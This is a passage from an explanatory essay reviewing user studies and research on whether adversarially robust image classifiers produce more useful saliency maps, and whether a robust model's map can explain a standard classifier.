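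For the knee images, maps from the network with one set of layers often highlighted fluid in the joint, which accompanies ligament injuries but also has other causes. The radiologists rated these maps low. But if the network did rely on the fluid, highlighting it was correct, as with the body hair in the skin-lesion maps, and a doctor would want to know that the network relied on it.

The study also did not compare the radiologists' diagnoses with and without the maps. Han and colleagues say the maps "may help to guide them to the right diagnosis" but call the maps' effect on clinical accuracy an open question.

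### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) directly tested the usefulness of saliency maps in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. Showing maps during the test could have given the answers away without teaching participants how the model works.

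In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animal tasks, the researchers chose images that the network got right half the time, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict its answers.

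The table gives the accuracy of people who had seen maps divided by the accuracy of people who had seen only images and answers. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The control map marks eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
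| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

A cleaner map helped in the first task. In the last session, people who had seen no maps correctly predicted 63% of the answers, compared with 73% for those who had seen vanilla gradients and 78% for those who had seen SmoothGrad. Only SmoothGrad's overall gain was statistically significant. To discover this network's bias, people only had to see whether the bright area was on the animal or behind it, and noise makes that harder. On the leaves, however, the noisy vanilla gradient was as useful as SmoothGrad, and both gains were significant. No map helped significantly with the foxes.

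Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A map that highlights the ears of both species doesn't show whether the network responds to their length, colour or shape. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike (as measured by LPIPS). Sharper edges on the same ears would not necessarily solve this problem.

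Usefulness was also weakly related to scores on the deletion test, and the relationship may have been negative. The comparison covered only six methods and three tasks, so the evidence is limited, but it gives no reason to assume that a better deletion score makes a map more helpful.

Maps can also help people anticipate a network's errors while leading them to expect errors that don't happen. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) had people predict a network's answers for ordinary photographs and for "natural adversarial" ones, which are unaltered photographs that the network gets wrong. Without help, people predicted its correct answers much better than its mistakes. In the study's regression, where a positive number means better predictions, showing only saliency maps had an effect of +1.01 on the natural adversarial images, +0.72 on ordinary images that the network got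 wrong, and −0.70 on ordinary images that it got right.

### Noticing a wrong answer

People with a saliency map often want to decide whether to accept the model's answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 online participants. Each saw a photograph, a standard 34-layer network's label for it and the network's confidence. Some also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images with the same label. All of them then judged whether the label was right.

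The heatmaps came from GradCAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label on its own. Another group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made without using the classifier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people who saw only the label and the confidence were right 85% of the time. All three heatmaps raised this to about 87–89%. The map made without the classifier also helped, so at least some of the gain may come from directing attention to the object rather than from information about the model.

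The results for dog breeds were worse. On a mixture of ordinary and adversarial photographs, people were right 61.7% of the time without a heatmap and 56.7% with one from extremal perturbation, a significant drop. On adversarial dog photographs, showing people heatmaps or similar training images tended to make them accept the network's wrong labels. The heatmaps usually marked a broad part of the dog's body, which looks like a sensible reason for choosing almost any breed. Greater trust can do this kind of harm, although these heatmaps came from GradCAM and extremal perturbation, not from the gradients of a robust model.

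Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people made better decisions when heatmaps located the object better. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on how they measured location. In the other cases it was close to zero. Nourelahi and colleagues found that gradient maps located objects better in the robust models they tested, but these correlations suggest that better location alone would do little to help people judge whether a label is correct.

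They had planned to include the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients but dropped both after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. A robust model might have produced maps clean enough to include. Colin and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* did not compare standard and robust models. No study appears to have given people saliency maps from both kinds of model and tested whether the maps help them predict or debug the model.

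Such a study would need, for each model, a group that sees no maps. Suppose people predict a standard model's answers correctly 60% of the time without maps and 66% with them, but predict a robust model's answers correctly 75% of the time either way. The robust model would be easier to predict, but its maps would not have helped. Adding a group that sees object outlines made without the classifier would show whether any gain from the robust model's maps comes from the gradient itself.

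### Changing what people see

Robust models may supply the missing "what" in another way. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that when gradients are interpretable, adversarial examples could serve as explanations. If an attack changes a network's classification from 0 to 6 by closing a loop at the bottom of the digit, the change shows something about what the network classifies as a 6.

One experiment tested part of this idea with 11 people, who each saw 30 images of handwritten digits or house numbers. Adversarial attacks had altered the images so that a network predicted a chosen wrong digit. The network was a standard one, one trained with a gradient penalty, or one with another defence. Participants gave the two labels they thought a reasonable classifier would be most likely to choose, or said that no label fitted.

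| Result | Standard, handwritten | Gradient penalty, handwritten | Standard, house numbers | Gradient penalty, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choice was the wrong digit | 2.0% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| The mistake was "reasonable" | 26.0% | 41.8% | 63.3% | 81.5% |

The differences in reasonable mistakes were suggestive but not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The measure also counted a mistake as reasonable if the participant found the image unrecognisable, so an attack could score well by making the digit unreadable. For the handwritten digits, the attack kept changing pixels until it fooled the network or reached a limit. Attacks on a network that is harder to fool could therefore produce more heavily altered images, which would be more likely to fool people too. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

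Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, avoided the problem of unequal changes by setting the same limit on the size of the changes for every network. They used PGD to alter photographs with a standard ResNet50 and three adversarially trained ones. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The largest changes in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

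With a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3, changes of this size made people choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from the standard network had little effect, as did blending in a photograph of the new category. A network trained at a budget of 10 needed slightly larger changes than the one trained at 3 to get the same effect, so more robustness was not always better.

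This is strong evidence that the gradients of some robust models point towards changes that matter to human perception, because it rests on people's answers and not on a stand-in such as LPIPS. It doesn't show that people understand these models, since the participants saw only images produced by many gradient steps, not saliency maps, and did not try to predict a network's output. Changing a person's answer also typically took an image change about twice as large as changing a robust network's output, so in many images a person still sees the original animal when the network already classifies it as another.

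Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found a similar mismatch with newer models. Sixty people chose between two categories for images designed to make pairs of classifiers disagree. On average, the 17 robust models that had not been used to make the images agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. Ordinary photographs would probably produce fewer disagreements, but on images like these, someone who expects a robust model to choose the same category they would will often be wrong. A plausible saliency map could encourage that expectation.

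### A prediction test with other pictures

The study closest to the missing comparison uses feature visualisations, images made by following the gradient to activate one unit inside a network as strongly as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet50. They chose 84 units at random from each network. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new photographs activated it more. The example images were either feature visualisations or natural photographs.

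People predicted the responses of individual units much more accurately from feature visualisations of the robust ResNet50 than from those of the standard one, and the difference was statistically significant. With natural photographs, most differences between the nine networks were not significant, which suggests that the robust network's advantage came largely from clearer visualisations rather than from units that were easier to predict in general. This is evidence that robust training can make pictures derived from gradients more useful to people. But people were not asked to predict the network's answer, and a feature visualisation does not explain why a network labelled a particular photograph "boat".

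Natural photographs still helped people more than feature visualisations did for every network tested with both, including the robust one. The test was also easy, because the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two other networks, accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to chance. They did not repeat this harder test with the robust network.

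## What does a robust model's map tell us about an ordinary model?

Suppose a harbour office sorts its photographs with a standard classifier whose gradient maps look like static. An engineer trains a robust copy of the network on the same photographs, gets a clean map that follows the hull, and offers it as an explanation of the classifier in use. The objection is that this map describes a different network:

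1. The two models have different weights.
2. They use partly different features of the image.
3. A gradient map is evidence only about the model whose gradient it is.

If all this is right, the clean map doesn't show what the office's classifier uses.

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so different weights alone prove little. The last claim is also too strong, because a map of one model can be indirect evidence about another if there are independent reasons to think that both use the same features. The objection therefore depends mostly on how much the features differ. A milder version of the objection applies to SmoothGrad. Its map is also the gradient of another function, but that function is an average of the original network's outputs.

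### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

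$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition. In the earlier example of an image with 3,072 weak values and one strong pixel, the weak values together are such a feature, because a small ℓ∞ attack can reverse them, and the strong pixel is a robust feature.

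Suppose now that each weak value differs from mid-grey by its own amount, chosen at random between 0 and 0.015. A standard linear model that weights each value by this difference gets about 72% of its average score from the weak values. With the usual cap at the 99th percentile, its gradient map looks like static, which accurately reflects the model. The robust model's map is still a single dot. The standard model uses that pixel too, but the dot omits the weak values, which supply most of the standard model's score.

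To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class. They used that class as the label, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance.

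In that version, they chose the wrong labels at random. In a harder version, they gave every class one fixed wrong label, so a network that learned what a dog looks like would call real dogs "cat". Accuracy was still 43.7%, and 64.4% on a simplified ImageNet. An ordinary network therefore learns these patterns even when visible features would predict the training labels just as well. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network's answers depend on the patterns, because the attack probably made them much stronger than they are in unaltered photographs.

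Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute that these features are truly useful. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels on images containing only non-robust features reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. When they trained a diffusion model on the same images and classified from its internal features, the figure was 14.1%, compared with 86.1% for images containing only robust features. They call non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This matters for the theory of adversarial examples, but it doesn't justify using a robust model's map to explain an ordinary one, because a faithful map has to show any shortcuts the classifier uses.

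*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Some attacks may instead exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights, rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". The gradient responds to all of this and to the grain from ReLUs and max-pooling. A noisy map can therefore show the model's slopes accurately even if some specks don't mark a pattern that helps predict the class.

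### Shape, texture and fine detail

Standard and robust networks also differ in how they use patterns that people can see. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), a standard ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "Indian elephant".

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this. They repainted test photographs in the style of random paintings, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. For comparison, they included an underfitted standard network about as inaccurate on ordinary photographs as the robust ones. The repainted columns cover only images the model had classified correctly before repainting.

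| Training | Caltech-256 | Repainted | Tiny ImageNet | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 17% | 72% | 7% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69% | 10% | 60% | 7% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 66% | 20% | 54% | 19% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, 4 | 74% | 23% | 64% | 21% |

The robust networks did better, and the underfitted network's results show that lower accuracy was not the reason. But every network failed on most of the repainted images, so even the robust ones do not recognise objects by shape the way a person does.

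Filtering the Caltech-256 images produced a much larger difference. When only the coarse structure was left, the standard network classified 15.8% of the images correctly and a robust one 71.1%. When only the fine detail was left, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%. The standard network's lower score on coarse structure could merely mean that unfamiliar images reduce its accuracy more, but that wouldn't explain why it did better than the robust network on fine detail. The standard network can classify some images correctly from fine detail that the robust network barely uses.

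The size of the difference depends on how the standard network was trained. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduces the preference for texture, while random cropping increases it. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the hidden units of robust networks mostly detect simple, low-level features and favour neither shape nor texture strongly, so "shape" is too simple a description of what these networks learn.

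There is therefore good evidence that the two kinds of model use partly different features. Anyone who uses a map of one to explain the other needs to show that both models use the feature in question.

### Borrowing the map anyway

Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, claim that a robust model's maps can explain its standard counterpart, and even do so more faithfully than the standard model's own gradients. They tried this in two ways. One was to use the robust model's SmoothGrad maps directly. The other was to train an "explainer", a small network E that turns the activations h of the classifier's last convolutional layer into a map. They trained it together with the classifier, using the loss

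$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|E(h)-g(f',x)\|_2$$

where g(f′, x) is the map of the robust model f′. They measured faithfulness with ROAR. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy after they replaced the 80% of pixels with the highest scores, so lower is better.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.2% | 38.3% |
| Standard model, plain gradient | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| Standard model, SmoothGrad | 69.9% | 32.7% |
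| Standard model, covering patches | 57.7% | 24.1% |
| Robust model, SmoothGrad | 63.7% | 26.5% |
| Explainer | 54.9% | 19.8% |

The robust model's maps score better on ROAR than the standard model's gradients, but this is little evidence about the standard model, because ROAR, like DiffROAR, never runs the model being explained. The maps would get the same score if they were presented as explanations of a third classifier. They will describe the standard model fairly well if it relies on the most informative pixels, but ROAR doesn't test whether it does.

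Even by this measure, borrowing the robust model's maps was unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Covering patches of the image and recording the standard model's response scored better at every removal rate, although it took far more computation than a gradient.

The explainer is more closely connected to the classifier because it takes the classifier's activations as input. Zeng and colleagues replaced the weights of the last group of layers with noise and found that the map changed. This shows that the map depends on those activations, as the output of any network given them would, but not that it marks what the classifier uses. The training target comes entirely from the robust model, so a perfect explainer would reproduce the robust model's map. The explainer also doesn't use the final layer, which turns the activations into logits, so swapping the "boat" and "dog" outputs would leave the map unchanged.

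An explainer trained on the standard model's SmoothGrad maps scored close to random. Zeng and colleagues take this as proof that robust maps help, but the explainer may have scored poorly because a small network cannot reproduce grainy maps from the last layer's coarse activations. Running ROAD on the original classifier would have tested their claim more directly.

### Deploying the robust model instead

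A simpler reply to the objection is to deploy the robust model. Its map then describes the model that makes the decisions, so we don't have to infer anything about one network from another. However, the robust model is less accurate than the ordinary one.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.7% under a standard set of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list gets 94.8% and 0%. That makes robustness look almost free, but the robust network is far larger and its training used 300 million additional synthetic images. The best standard models reach 99.5%, so the robust one makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. (Its accuracy under attack may understate its robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced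 it, reports that people also misclassify many of the attacked images that it gets wrong.)

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture. The most robust one got 78.8% of unaltered images right, compared with 91.0% for the best standard model, and 62.1% of attacked images. The 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact standard match and the same ℓ∞ budget were on average 7.9 points less accurate. The newest robust models in these comparisons date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

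The robust model may also use worse evidence, such as the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks for reliance on backgrounds. One test measured how much accuracy dropped when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for the standard network in nine of the ten ℓ2-trained models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones. For the ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 budget, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50. A test with birds on land and water backgrounds gave a similar result, with larger gaps in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

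Their explanation, worked out for linear regression, is that an ℓ2 attack must divide a limited total change among the features, so a model can weaken the attack by spreading its weight over more of them. Suppose the hull and the date stamp each have the value 1 in boat photographs. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give a score of 1, but an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 lowers the first score by 0.10 and the second by only 0.07. ℓ2 training therefore favours using the stamp as well. An ℓ∞ attack of the same size can change each feature by the full 0.1, so it lowers both scores by 0.10, and ℓ∞ training doesn't favour adding the stamp. It does favour the stamp if the stamp has a stronger contrast. With a value of 3, the stamp alone gives a score of 1 with a weight of only 1/3, and the ℓ∞ attack lowers that score by just 0.03.

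A deployed robust model's map could therefore highlight the stamp or the water and be correct. But if someone uses a robust copy's map to explain a standard model, the map can leave out fine detail that the standard model uses and, because of the same result, show a background that matters less to the standard model.

A clean map also does not mean that the robust model classifies images as people do. Reznik used four robust models to build images on which pairs of them would disagree, and each model matched people's choices on these images only about half the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two models could agree with the person on each image. But none of the four matched people much more often than the others did. The images were not simply ambiguous, since the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

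### An auditor and a developer

An auditor who has to find out whether the harbour office's standard classifier recognises boats by the date stamp can use a robust copy's map to choose what to test, but not to settle the question. The office's classifier may depend on the stamp even if the map shows only the hull, and if the map does show the stamp, adversarial training may have created that dependence in the copy.

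The auditor can test the classifier itself. Suppose covering the stamp removes the label "boat" from 400 of 1,000 photographs, while covering an equally large patch of water removes it from 20. Covering the water measures the effect of covering anything at all, so the difference is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the stamp. Pasting the stamp onto pictures of empty water would show whether the stamp alone is enough to produce the label. To look for patterns that nobody can point to, the auditor could filter out a little fine detail (Zhang and Zhu did this more drastically) and count how many answers change.

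An auditor who also wants a clean picture can compute one from the deployed model. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) proposed boundary attributions, which combine the directions perpendicular to the model's nearby decision boundaries. These give sharper maps even for models that are not robust. The auditor's report should state that these maps describe the boundaries around the photograph rather than the slope at the photograph.

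A developer who can still choose the training method could train a robust model. If the system has to resist attacks, that may be reason enough, and the more readable gradients are an added benefit. Otherwise, the maps have to make up for the lost accuracy. With a gap of 8.5 points, the robust model would make about 8,500 more mistakes in 100,000 photographs, so its maps would have to help staff catch at least that many more mistakes than they would with the standard model.

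Robust training lowers accuracy less when the perturbation budget is small. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, Zhang and Zhu's networks lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on Caltech-256. Lunk and colleagues found that even budgets with little effect on accuracy made gradients sparser. The developer could also keep the standard model and make its maps with GradCAM or a related method, as Nourelahi and colleagues recommend. The developer should run the auditor's stamp test on each remaining candidate, because a robust model, especially one trained against ℓ2 attacks, may depend on the stamp more than the standard model does.
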